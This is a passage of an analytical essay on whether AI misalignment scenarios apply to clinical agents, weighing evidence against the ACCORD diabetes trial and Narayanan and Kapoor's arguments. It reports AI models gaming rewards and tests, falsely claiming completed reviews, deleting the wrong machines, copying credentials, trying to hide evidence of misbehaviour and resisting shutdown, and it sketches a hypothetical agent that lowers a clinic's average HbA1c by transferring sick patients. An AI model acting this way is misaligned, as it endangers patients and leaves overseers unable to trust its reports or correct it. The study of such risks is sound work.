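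The researchers added a penalty for both tricks. To detect vagueness, the grader now compares each diagnosis with the related but wrong diagnoses that doctors considered in the original case. A diagnosis that also matches most of those is too vague to be useful.

*Doctor-R1* (2025) describes a model trained to interview patients, using eight separate ratings as its reward. Early in training, the model repeated sympathetic remarks that raised its empathy score but gave little information. The researchers noticed because they read about 50 high-scoring conversations a day. *Reward Hacking Mitigation using Verifiable Composite Rewards* (2025) reports a cruder form of reward hacking in medical question answering. The model was required to reason in a marked section before answering, but it sometimes wrote only the answer in that section and still received the reward.

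A score can also be misleading without any deliberate trick. HealthBench, OpenAI's test of answers to health questions, gives points for each useful item in an answer, so longer answers tend to score higher. A developer who trained a model on the raw score would therefore reward wordiness. GPT-5.1 originally scored 64.2 and GPT-5.2 scored 60.7, but GPT-5.1's answers were about 60 per cent longer. After OpenAI corrected for length, GPT-5.2 was ahead, with 56.8 to GPT-5.1's 50.9.

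These cases are good evidence that medical knowledge and subject matter do not prevent specification gaming. They are mild, though, because none of the models was treating patients and the researchers found the tricks by looking at the output instead of relying on the score. Most of the evidence on more capable agents comes from general-purpose models doing office work and programming.

### Cheating and false reports in general models

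Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues built eight settings in which a model could score well by doing something its users would not want. In one, a sales agent was short of its quota on the last day of the quarter and could meet it by logging a colleague's sale as its own. In another, a customer service agent had to send each customer a link for rating the conversation, and could leave the link out when a customer was angry. A clinic that judges its agent by a patient satisfaction survey would give the agent the same opportunity.

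Every leading model tested gamed most of the settings at least some of the time. Grok 4 did so most often, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 did so least often. Most of these models are from 2025, so the rates may not apply to current ones. A more lasting result is that, in four pairs of open models, the version trained to reason by reinforcement learning gamed the settings 32 to 170 per cent more often than the version it came from.

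Telling a model not to exploit a particular weakness, or letting it decline a task it couldn't do, reduced the gaming substantially but did not eliminate it. In a clinic, letting the model decline would mean giving it an easy way to hand the patient to a member of staff.

METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment, or using strategies the task forbids, to get a better result. It detected cheating at a higher rate in Sol than in any other public model it had tested with its standard agent software. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

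The cheating made it almost impossible to measure what Sol can do. METR normally estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured in hours of skilled human work. Sol's estimate was 11.3 hours if METR counted the cheating attempts as failures, 71 hours if it left them out, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considers none of these figures robust. A hospital that judged an agent by a score the agent could game would have the same problem.

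METR also warns that prompts and task wording can affect how often a model cheats. OpenAI had the right to review the post before publication, but METR says this did not change its conclusions.

False reports of finished work are probably more relevant to a clinic than exploits in test software. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to review sets of files, such as a billing program or a collection of mathematical proofs. All the files fitted within the amount of text each model could process at once. They then checked each run's log to see which files the agent had opened, and counted a file as read if the agent had seen at least one line unique to it.

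Even by this lenient standard, the agents skipped at least one file in 67.9 per cent of runs. In 80.4 per cent of these incomplete runs, the final report was misleading because it either claimed a complete review or didn't mention the gap. Misleading reports therefore occurred in about 54.6 per cent of all runs. Claude Fable 5 opened every file more often than any other agent, but only in 47 of 100 runs.

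The researchers had hidden defects in the files, and agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed them about 1.8 times as often as agents that had opened every file. The researchers did not encourage cheating in the prompts, and even instructed the agents to explain what their reviews had covered. Smyth and colleagues do not try to determine whether the agents intended to mislead, but the intention makes no difference to a doctor who relies on the report.

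### Staying within scope

An agent can also exceed its permissions. When OpenAI simulated how its staff use Sol, the model went beyond what users intended more often than GPT-5.5 did, though still rarely. OpenAI attributes most of this to the model's eagerness to finish the task and its tendency to treat an action as allowed unless someone has clearly prohibited it.

In one incident, a user authorised Sol to delete three virtual machines (simulated computers). Sol could not find them under the names it had, so it picked three others, stopped the programs running on them and deleted files without asking. In another, when a job could not read its files, Sol searched for stored login credentials and copied them to another machine. In a third, Sol wrote in a research draft that an equation had been computed and verified, although it had not done the computation.

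Similar failures could happen in medicine. An agent that cannot find a patient's record might choose the record of someone with a similar name, and an agent without access to a drug list might use a doctor's login to get it. These would be serious errors even though the agent was trying to complete a legitimate task for the user.

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in internal tests the model tended to go beyond its tasks without checking back, and sometimes gave inaccurate reports of what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had not quite met the bar on either point.

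Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* reports that the model had also become less likely to stop before finishing a task, which is something users want. Jain said it was difficult to balance keeping an agent within its permitted scope with letting it push through obstacles. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that OpenAI plans to keep the underlying model and use reinforcement learning that rewards the correct behaviour. This may work, but it depends on a grader that can recognise when an agent has exceeded its scope or misreported its work.

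The most serious known example came in July 2026, when OpenAI agents that were supposed to work in isolation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test.

### Resistance to correction

The familiar reason for a machine to resist shutdown is that it cannot pursue its goal once it is off. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes another way resistance can arise, in which training confuses steps toward a goal with the goal itself. If people want an agent to shut down and reward it for each step toward shutdown, the agent may collect more reward by repeating the steps than by finishing. A medical agent that earned points for every useful question before handing a patient to a doctor could have a similar reason to postpone the handover.

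*The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) traces an agent's resistance to correction to the same persistence that makes it useful for long tasks. Suppose a record agent sends a prescription to a pharmacy and the request fails. The agent should try again if the pharmacy's system was briefly offline, but if a pharmacist stopped the order because the dose looked wrong, resending it with different wording would be resistance to correction. The agent may receive only a failed request in both cases, so the pharmacy's software has to report the reason for the failure, and the agent's training has to make it treat the two cases differently.

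The same paper interprets two well-known experiments in this way. A model resisted an attempt to shut it down in Palisade Research's experiment, and a model used blackmail in one of Anthropic's. Uuk and colleagues examined how much such experiments can prove. They selected 19 influential studies of behaviour that could lead to a loss of control. Three of the researchers separately rated whether each study measured what it claimed to measure, whether it covered it fully, and whether its findings were likely to apply outside the laboratory.

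Uuk and colleagues rated the evidence for self-preservation as "weakly plausible", and gave the same rating to the evidence for reward hacking, another name for specification gaming. The rating describes the quality of the evidence, not how likely the behaviour is. None of the 19 studies did well on whether its results apply in real use. The review probably included too many striking results, because studies that find nothing attract less attention. On the other hand, it covers only systems available up to mid-2025, and they note that realistic tests of the most dangerous behaviour may be impossible to run responsibly.

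OpenAI's more recent observations of Sol are mixed. The company rates misbehaviour from 0 to 4 and reserves level 4 for actions that are part of a broader harmful plan. It had seen none from Sol. In the incident with the virtual machines, the model stopped when the user objected, though it might already have destroyed unsaved work. But OpenAI told METR about the model's attempts to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. Hiding evidence makes correction harder even if the model never refuses an order to stop.

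METR was somewhat reassured that this behaviour was obvious enough for OpenAI to catch. It would be more worried about a later model that showed much less of it, because that model might have learned to avoid detection.

### What clinical agents have done so far

There is very little published evidence of this kind about clinical agents themselves. Nobody appears to have reported a case in which an agent working with real patients gamed its objective, or tested whether one would resist correction. In the Boston study of AMIE, no supervisor stopped a conversation, so the study could not show how the system behaves when stopped.

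In Amazon's simulated test, one of the weaker models, Qwen3-Next-80B, frequently told patients that it had booked an appointment or requested a refill when it had not used the tool at all. The strongest models never did this, but some of their errors were subtler. For example, an agent could miss that the software had returned the nearest free slot instead of the one the patient wanted, and confirm it. The weaker models often acted before the patient had agreed.

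Many failures that look like gaming are probably ordinary errors of judgement. *PhysicianBench* (2026) describes a task in which Claude Opus 4.6 had to manage the care of a woman whose adrenal glands were underactive because her pituitary gland was not signalling them properly. The agent found the right records but confidently decided that the adrenal glands themselves were diseased. It then recommended fludrocortisone, a hormone drug that she did not need and that can cause high blood pressure. The agent gained nothing from the mistake, so a better reward would not necessarily have prevented it, though more medical skill might have.

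Existing medical benchmarks are also poorly suited to finding false reports by agents. *Same Patient, Different Order* (2026) points out that MedAgentBench never carries out the orders an agent places. It checks only that each order is in a readable format, then returns a success message. The benchmark therefore cannot show what an agent would tell a doctor if a real order failed.

### From code to medicine

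There are good reasons to expect some of the general evidence to apply to clinical agents, because they run on the same families of models and a new prompt does not remove habits acquired in training. Studies summarised in *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) also suggest that bad habits can spread from one kind of task to another. In one study, researchers trained a model to write insecure code without disclosing it, and the model then misbehaved in response to unrelated prompts. In an Anthropic study, a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks later behaved in ways resembling sabotage in some tests, though certain countermeasures reduced the effect.

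The size of the effect may be quite different, though. In experiments by Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues, training in reasoning raised the rate of gaming by an average of 301 per cent in coding settings but by only 43 per cent in the others. If a model gamed 10 per cent of tasks before such training, the rate would rise to about 40 per cent in coding and 14 per cent elsewhere. The researchers suggest that the difference may arise because much of the training consists of coding tasks. They expect gaming to increase in other areas as developers train on a wider range of work.

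Coding and security tests also give an agent more to exploit, because they often have an automatic scorer whose program the agent may be able to find and read. A clinical agent in use usually cannot see the figures by which the hospital judges it, so it would have fewer chances to search for a loophole in them. It could still act on habits from earlier training, such as presenting work as finished.

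The file reviews are the closest match to clinical work, because doctors may ask an agent to read years of notes before a visit. An agent that skipped a few documents and still reported a full review could miss an allergy or an abnormal scan. Nobody has run the same test on patient records, so the rate of 546 misleading summaries per 1,000 may not apply to them. Amazon's strongest agents never claimed an action they had not taken, which is encouraging, but those conversations had at most 15 turns and the agent had the patient's profile from the start.

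A clinic's instructions could make its agent more or less likely to overstep. OpenAI found that Sol can be more prone to overstep when the prompt stresses persistence. A clinic that tells its agent never to give up until the patient has an appointment may therefore get more bookings, including more unauthorised ones.

Hospitals can detect some false reports by checking the log. If an agent claims that it booked an appointment or read a scan report, the log can show whether it did. The log is much less useful for the man on the blood thinner. It would show that he has an appointment on Thursday and that the agent never asked about bleeding, but a person with medical knowledge would have to recognise that the question was necessary.

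## The thought experiments tested against clinical agents

No clinical agent tested so far meets all six assumptions of the cancer stories. This comparison uses a sepsis alarm as the narrow tool and ChatGPT Health as the triage chatbot.

| Assumption | Narrow tool | AMIE | MIRA | Triage chatbot | Doctronic | UpDoc |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed objective | Yes: it may count all mistakes equally | Partly: it aims at a good diagnosis, not at recovery | Partly: a case ends at admission, whatever follows | Partly: nobody chose how it weighs its two kinds of error | Partly: a correct renewal can cost a patient a useful visit | Partly: blood sugar stands in for health |
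| Planning | No: it calculates one score | Yes: it chooses questions and plans later visits | Yes: it lists next steps and revises them | Barely: it answers at once or after a few questions | No: it collects facts for one decision | Barely: a fixed rule sets each dose |
| Wide action space | No: it alerts or stays silent | Partly: it can write anything but order nothing | Partly: it has 85,000 options, all ordinary hospital orders | No: it picks one of a few urgency levels | No: it renews or hands over | No: it changes insulin within set limits |
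| Great capability | No: it answers one question | Partly: it diagnoses well, mostly with actors | Partly: it diagnoses well, but only eight diseases | Partly: it knows a lot but often lacks the facts | Unclear: the pilot covers only renewals | No: it handles insulin for one disease |
| Action without prior review | Partly: staff check its alerts but not its silence | Partly: patients read its messages at once, with a physician watching | Only in a sandbox: its orders reach no patient | Yes: its advice goes straight to the public | Not yet: a physician approves each renewal | Partly: a clinician approves the limits, not each dose |
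| Resistance to correction | No: the hospital can switch it off | None seen: the supervisor could end any conversation | Not tested: nobody tried to interrupt it | None seen: OpenAI could replace the tested version | None seen: the state can end the pilot | None seen: the clinician can change the plan |

Every system has an objective that is at least partly flawed, as the thought experiments assume, and this is as true of the sepsis alarm as of the agents. MIRA most resembles the machines in the thought experiments because it plans and has the most actions to choose from, but it has never treated a real patient.

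UpDoc is the hardest to classify. In June 2026, its maker announced that the FDA had cleared what the company calls the first medical software with language models that talk to patients, according to McGuireWoods' *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens* (2026). The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* describes a system in two parts. One part talks with the patient and collects readings, and the other calculates the insulin dose by a rule that the clinician has configured. The clinician's settings include the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses and the blood-sugar target. UpDoc is therefore closer to a narrow tool with a conversational front end than to a language model that decides how much insulin people take.

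The FDA summary lists no clinical studies. The agency compared UpDoc with an earlier insulin system, d-Nav, and reviewed usability tests and software documents. It also agreed in advance to some later changes, such as a new upper limit on the dose a clinician can configure, or added doses at mealtimes, as long as the dosing rule stays fixed. *UpDoc Debuts First FDA-Cleared Clinical AI Platform*, the company's announcement on the website of its investor Cathay Innovation, describes a broader role that includes facilitating laboratory orders and coordinating with care teams as well as adjusting drugs.

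### Lowering a clinic's average blood sugar

Suppose a clinic tells an agent to lower the average blood sugar of its diabetic patients. The usual measure is HbA1c, the percentage of haemoglobin that has sugar attached to it, which reflects blood sugar over the past two or three months. Of the clinic's 100 diabetic patients, 80 have an HbA1c of 7 per cent and 20 have 10 per cent, so the average is 7.6 per cent. The clinic wants healthier patients, but it has told the agent only to lower the average.

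If the agent can only give advice, it can urge patients to eat far too little or tell those with the highest readings that another clinic would suit them better. If the clinic uses home readings instead of laboratory tests, the agent can suggest that patients measure when their blood sugar is usually lowest. All of this requires the patient's cooperation, and a doctor who hears about the advice can contradict it.

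If the agent is allowed to adjust drugs, it can raise everyone's insulin. Too much insulin causes hypoglycaemia, in which blood sugar falls so low that a person may become confused, faint or have a seizure. Average blood sugar can hide these lows. A patient who spends half the day at 40 mg/dL and half at 200 averages 120, which scores better than a patient who stays at 130 all day, even though the first patient is in danger. UpDoc's maximum dose and its rules for low readings exist to prevent this harm.

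Control of testing and enrolment lets the agent improve the figure without treating anyone:

- If it transfers the 20 patients with high readings, the average drops from 7.6 to 7.0.
- If it enrols 100 people with mild diabetes and an HbA1c of 6.5, the average drops to 7.05.
- If the clinic averages test results instead of patients, the agent can test the 80 well-controlled patients four times a year and the other 20 only once. The average is then about 7.2.

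To reach 7.0 by treatment, the agent would have to lower HbA1c by 3 points in each of the 20 patients, which would be slow and might not work. Patients who die drop out of the average, so if one of the 20 died, the average would improve slightly, for the same reason that Alexander's missile plan scores well.

The enrolment tricks are the furthest from anything a doctor would consider, but they take no medical skill and hardly any planning. Their danger therefore depends much more on what the clinic lets the agent control than on how clever the agent is.

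The clinic could block most of these tricks by following the original 100 patients wherever they go, testing them all on the same schedule, and counting deaths and severe hypoglycaemia separately. But it would still assume that a lower HbA1c is good for these patients.

### What happened in ACCORD

A large trial tested that assumption without any AI. The Action to Control Cardiovascular Risk in Diabetes trial (ACCORD) enrolled people in the United States and Canada who had type 2 diabetes and a high risk of heart disease. Earlier studies had linked higher HbA1c to more heart attacks and strokes, so it was reasonable to expect that lowering it would help. Gerstein, Miller and colleagues (2008), in *Effects of intensive glucose lowering in type 2 diabetes*, reported these results:

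| | Intensive treatment | Standard treatment |
|---|---|---|
| HbA1c target | Below 6.0% | 7.0–7.9% |
| Median HbA1c after one year | 6.4% | 7.5% |
| Patients with a heart attack, a stroke or cardiovascular death | 352 | 371 |
| Deaths from any cause | 257 | 203 |

The intensive group's median HbA1c fell from 8.1 to 6.4 per cent, which was short of the target, but its risk of death was 22 per cent higher than the standard group's (95 per cent confidence interval, 1 to 46 per cent). With just over 5,100 patients in each group, this amounted to about one additional death for every 95 patients treated intensively. Someone who saw only the HbA1c results would have called the treatment a success. The investigators stopped the intensive treatment after an average of 3.5 years.

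Researchers still disagree about why more people died. *Clinical and pathophysiological links between hypoglycemia and cardiovascular risk* connects the deaths to hypoglycaemia. According to *Glucose control and cardiovascular outcomes*, 16.2 per cent of the intensive group had a severe episode, compared with 5.1 per cent of the standard group. But Riddle, Ambrosius and colleagues (2010), in *Epidemiologic Relationships Between A1C and All-Cause Mortality*, found that the additional risk was concentrated in patients whose HbA1c stayed above 7 per cent despite intensive treatment, while patients who reached low levels did not seem to be at higher risk. This analysis cannot establish the cause, because the researchers planned it only after the trial had begun and patients whose blood sugar would not come down may have differed in other ways.

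Other evidence makes the result less certain. ADVANCE, a trial with 11,140 patients, also reached a median of 6.4 per cent and found no significant change in deaths. A later reanalysis of ACCORD, *Protective effect of intensive glucose lowering therapy on all-cause mortality*, reports a benefit after adjusting for patients who switched treatments. ACCORD is therefore poor evidence that low blood sugar is dangerous in itself, but much better evidence that a treatment can improve a respected measure without bringing the expected benefit, and may do serious harm.

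The blood-sugar agent would keep intensifying treatment for the patients with the highest readings, even when the treatment failed, because they offer the largest possible improvement in the average. If Riddle and colleagues are right, this would be a mistake, since intensive treatment looked most dangerous for those patients in ACCORD.

The ACCORD investigators noticed the extra deaths because they had a comparison group, which a clinic usually lacks. With 500 similar patients over the same period, a clinic could expect about 20 deaths under standard treatment and 25 under intensive treatment. A difference of five could easily be chance, so the clinic would see its average improve and have no good reason to suspect a problem.

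### The argument that the examples now apply

MIRA can plan, so the long-standing easy objection to the cancer thought experiments, that medical software cannot plan, no longer holds. Agents built on the same kinds of models have also gamed their objectives in office tasks and have concealed mistakes.

The way developers now train models is one reason to expect more of this. AI Frontiers' *Today's AIs Aren't Paperclip Maximizers. That Doesn't Mean They're Not Risky* (2025) argues that language models became fairly human-like because they learned by imitating people. Reasoning models then go through a second stage of training that rewards correct answers to problems a computer can check, such as mathematics. AlphaZero, which taught itself chess and other board games in a similar way, developed strategies that people find alien. The article warns that reasoning models could likewise drift away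 from human-like goals.

Medicine has many measures that could be used in such training. A computer can check an HbA1c result, for example, so a developer could easily use it as a reward. An agent trained for thousands of rounds to lower HbA1c would be much closer to the machines in the stories than a model that was only told to lower it in a prompt. UpDoc's doses follow a fixed rule, so such training could not change them, but a hospital could build an agent without that rule.

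The action space is also likely to grow. *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (Zhu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) surveys medical agents, mainly for imaging, and describes three levels of autonomy. At the lowest level, a clinician confirms every decision. At the middle level, the agent breaks up a task and uses tools by itself, but a clinician reviews its output before anyone acts on it. At the highest level, the agent runs whole workflows and calls a person only for exceptions. The survey finds that no current system fully achieves this, but it describes how developers could get there. Adding cooperating agents widens the choice of actions, and connecting an agent to another archive or specialist model often improves it more than further training does for the same effort. Developers therefore have an easy way to make an agent more useful, but it also gives the agent more means of doing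 harm.

The best reply is that agents have so far been bad at using additional actions. In GPAgentBench-2K, the simulated GPs made more mistakes as their options grew, and an agent that loses track of a consultation is unlikely to carry out a secret plan over several years. This argument is convincing for elaborate plans like the one in Russell's story, but less so for the blood-sugar agent, which needs only a list of patients and permission to transfer them.

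The argument is therefore strongest for simple harmful plans. Agents with wider permissions could carry them out with their current abilities, and one bad decision about enrolment would be enough to make such a plan possible.

### The argument that they still mislead

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known case for the opposite view in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They compare AI with electricity and the internet, which transformed society but stayed under human control. They expect AI to take decades to spread, especially where mistakes can cause serious harm.

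Narayanan and Kapoor criticise the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI that is told to make as many paperclips as possible and uses up the resources people need to survive. They ask how it would ever get that much power. Suppose a robot is told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible, and it ignores traffic laws or tries to steal the paperclips. Its owners would shut it down and redesign it. A system that takes orders too literally would therefore fail long before anyone trusted it with important decisions.

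Both halves of this argument have some support in medicine. Language models can usually identify what a request is for. In Amazon's simulated test, GPT-5.5 refused a beta-blocker to a patient with asthma, and a model that can identify that danger would probably also infer that a clinic does not want to lower its average by getting rid of sick people. Utah's staged pilots, which involve narrow tasks and initial review by physicians, resemble the gradual path that Narayanan and Kapoor describe. McGuireWoods, an American law firm, expects clinical AI to remain a support tool for clinicians, partly because state laws restrict who may practise medicine.

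One objection is that a system might behave well during tests and badly once it has more power. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that leading models already show some deception, but they regard it as an engineering problem. They argue that developers can look for deception inside the model, use other AI systems to detect it, and rely on controls outside the model if both fail. They also concede that training an agent to maximise a single score over a long period is notorious for producing specification gaming, but they think such agents would be more ineffective than dangerous in the real world.

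The claim that systems get power only after testing is weaker than it sounds, because a system can do well in tests and still fail in use. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves discuss a sepsis alarm from Epic, the medical records software company. The alarm had looked accurate in internal tests, partly because one of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which are used to treat sepsis. In hospitals, it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed physicians with false alerts. Narayanan and Kapoor use the case to explain why complex models spread slowly in medicine.

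But Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care* reports that 170 hospitals and care providers had adopted the alarm since 2017. It did not need FDA review, and nobody formally monitored its performance across sites. Scientific American also notes that hospitals across the country had adopted the alarm before evaluations found it much less accurate. The alarm could not treat anyone, so the hospitals did limit its power, but they adopted it without waiting for reliable evidence.

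Even a careful test covers only the actions available to the agent during the test. If the blood-sugar agent gives sensible advice for a year, the clinic learns little about what the agent would do if it controlled enrolment, because it never had the chance to transfer anyone. A clinic that widens the agent's permissions has to test it again with those permissions, preferably in a sandbox first.

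A pilot can also be too short to reveal harm. Riddle and colleagues report that death rates in the two ACCORD groups were equal for the first two years. In the third year, the rate under intensive treatment was twice that in the other group. A one-year pilot of an agent that used the same treatment would have shown no increase in deaths, even with a comparison group and thousands of patients.

Narayanan and Kapoor also call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that more research could show whether it is. Their example is an asteroid that astronomers gave a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. Whether it would hit was already determined, and further measurements resolved the uncertainty. The probability of a nuclear war, by contrast, mostly reflects events that have yet to happen.

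AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a direct reply to the essay, rejects giving speculative risks a separate category and lower priority. It also disputes that advanced AI will spread slowly and that controls can be sufficient if the AI's goals are wrong. On the first point, the asteroid example supports the critics at least as well as it supports Narayanan and Kapoor, since a 2 per cent chance was a good reason to keep measuring. Narayanan and Kapoor also want governments to fund research that reduces the uncertainty, so the two sides mainly disagree in practice about whether to restrict AI before that research produces results.

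Their argument works well against the most extreme medical stories. An agent that took "lower blood sugar" to mean "kill the patients" would be unlikely to get past a first demonstration. The argument works much less well when an agent chooses a plausible treatment that harms one patient in 95, because that harm is hard to detect in a person's work too.

### The argument that they describe organisations better

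People can confuse a measure with a benefit without a machine, as they did in ACCORD, where people chose the target, raised the doses and counted the deaths. A clinic or an insurer can also do everything the blood-sugar agent could, and may have a financial reason to.

An organisation meets several of the six assumptions better than any system in the table. It can plan years ahead, hire staff, buy other clinics, advertise for healthy patients and make it inconvenient for sick ones to stay. Outsiders rarely review its decisions before they take effect, and it can resist correction with lawyers and lobbyists. Payment by results, as in Medicare's ACCESS model, can give it an objective as incomplete as the one in Russell's story.

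Physicians noticed this problem at the time. A commentary in The Hospitalist said that ACCORD posed challenges for organisations that write treatment guidelines, and perhaps for schemes that pay doctors to follow them. It said the trial should not change ordinary treatment goals much. But if an insurer had paid clinics for every patient below 6 per cent, clinics would have lost money by abandoning that target when the results came out.

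Narayanan and Kapoor favour this explanation too. They think that if AI develops as they expect, the more important risks will come from people and organisations that use it to serve their own interests. They point out that companies in many industries, including meatpacking, steamboats and mining, neglected safety while others paid for the accidents, and that regulation stopped this by making the companies pay.

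Whether that works depends on how easily people can trace harm to its source. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast transport, where investigators can usually connect a crash to a faulty product, with social media, where researchers still argue about the algorithms' effects. The blood-sugar case includes both kinds of harm. If a patient has a seizure after an insulin overdose, the log shows who or what changed the dose. If the agent quietly steers 20 people to another clinic and some of them get worse there, the first clinic's records will show only an improvement.

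The main weakness of this argument is that people in organisations sometimes refuse. Suppose that each of the 20 transfers needs a different member of staff, and each has an independent 10 per cent chance of objecting. The chance that at least one objects is 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88 per cent. A single agent that handles all 20 transfers may also object, but its judgement will be much the same each time, so if it accepts the first transfer, it will probably accept the rest. Replacing the staff with an agent therefore removes a safeguard that managers may not know they have.

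Some failures also come from the agent alone. GPT-5.6 Sol deleted files on the wrong virtual machines, though no manager wanted it to. Better targets and payments would not prevent such failures, so a hospital would still need to restrict what the agent could access.

Still, the organisational reading fits the medical evidence best. The harm in ACCORD came from a target that experts had good reasons to choose, and most of the ways to cheat in the blood-sugar case are possible only if a manager gives the agent control of testing or enrolment. An agent mainly makes it easier to pursue a bad target for many patients at once, with fewer people who could object.

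### Whether partial fit means partial danger

A system that meets only one of the six assumptions may be quite safe, as danger is not necessarily proportional to the number met. For example, the FDA allows adults with type 2 diabetes to use Insulet's SmartAdjust, an automated insulin controller. It acts without a clinician approving each dose, but it has a narrow task and no wider goal.

For ordinary medical harm, a rough calculation is more useful than counting assumptions:

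extra deaths = patients × extra risk per year × years until someone stops it

In ACCORD, about 1.4 per cent of patients died each year under intensive treatment and 1.1 per cent under standard treatment, a difference of 0.3 percentage points. If an agent gave similar patients a treatment with the same effect, and the additional risk were constant, the numbers would be:

| Patients | Extra deaths if stopped after 1 year | Extra deaths if stopped after 3.5 years |
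|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.3 | 1 |
| 10,000 | 30 | 105 |
| 1,000,000 | 3,000 | 10,500 |

The additional risk in ACCORD appeared late, so these figures overstate the deaths in the first year. An agent could cause this harm without great capability or any intention to deceive. A flawed objective creates the additional risk, the lack of prior review exposes every patient to it, and slow correction prolongs the exposure. If any of the three numbers in the formula is close to zero, so is the harm. For harm of this kind, meeting some of the assumptions creates some of the danger, and the number of patients can matter more than how many assumptions the agent meets.

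The catastrophic conclusion is different because it follows only if the assumptions hold together. Alexander's machine cannot launch missiles without a wide action space, and it cannot get hold of them without great capability. If a committee reviews the plan first, the committee rejects it, so even a machine with a badly flawed objective and excellent planning produces nothing worse than a rejected proposal.

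Resistance to correction is the only assumption that some of the stories don't need. The missile plan takes only hours, so people have no time to intervene and the machine has little need to stop them. Russell's tumour plan takes years and would fail if anyone could switch the machine off. The slower a harmful plan is, the more it depends on the machine's ability to resist. Most medical treatment is slow, which gives clinicians a better chance to correct an agent if they can see the harm.

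The six assumptions could also be met by a combination of software and organisations. An insurer could supply the flawed target, a general-purpose model could do the planning, and a clinic could control testing and enrolment. A contract that made the clinic dependent on the target could slow any correction, even though the agent itself would stop as soon as someone told it to. This arrangement would be closer to the cancer stories than the agent alone. It would still lack the overwhelming capability of Alexander's superintelligence, because courts, regulators and other doctors could act against it. But it could harm thousands of people before they did, and a regulator who tested only the software might find nothing wrong.
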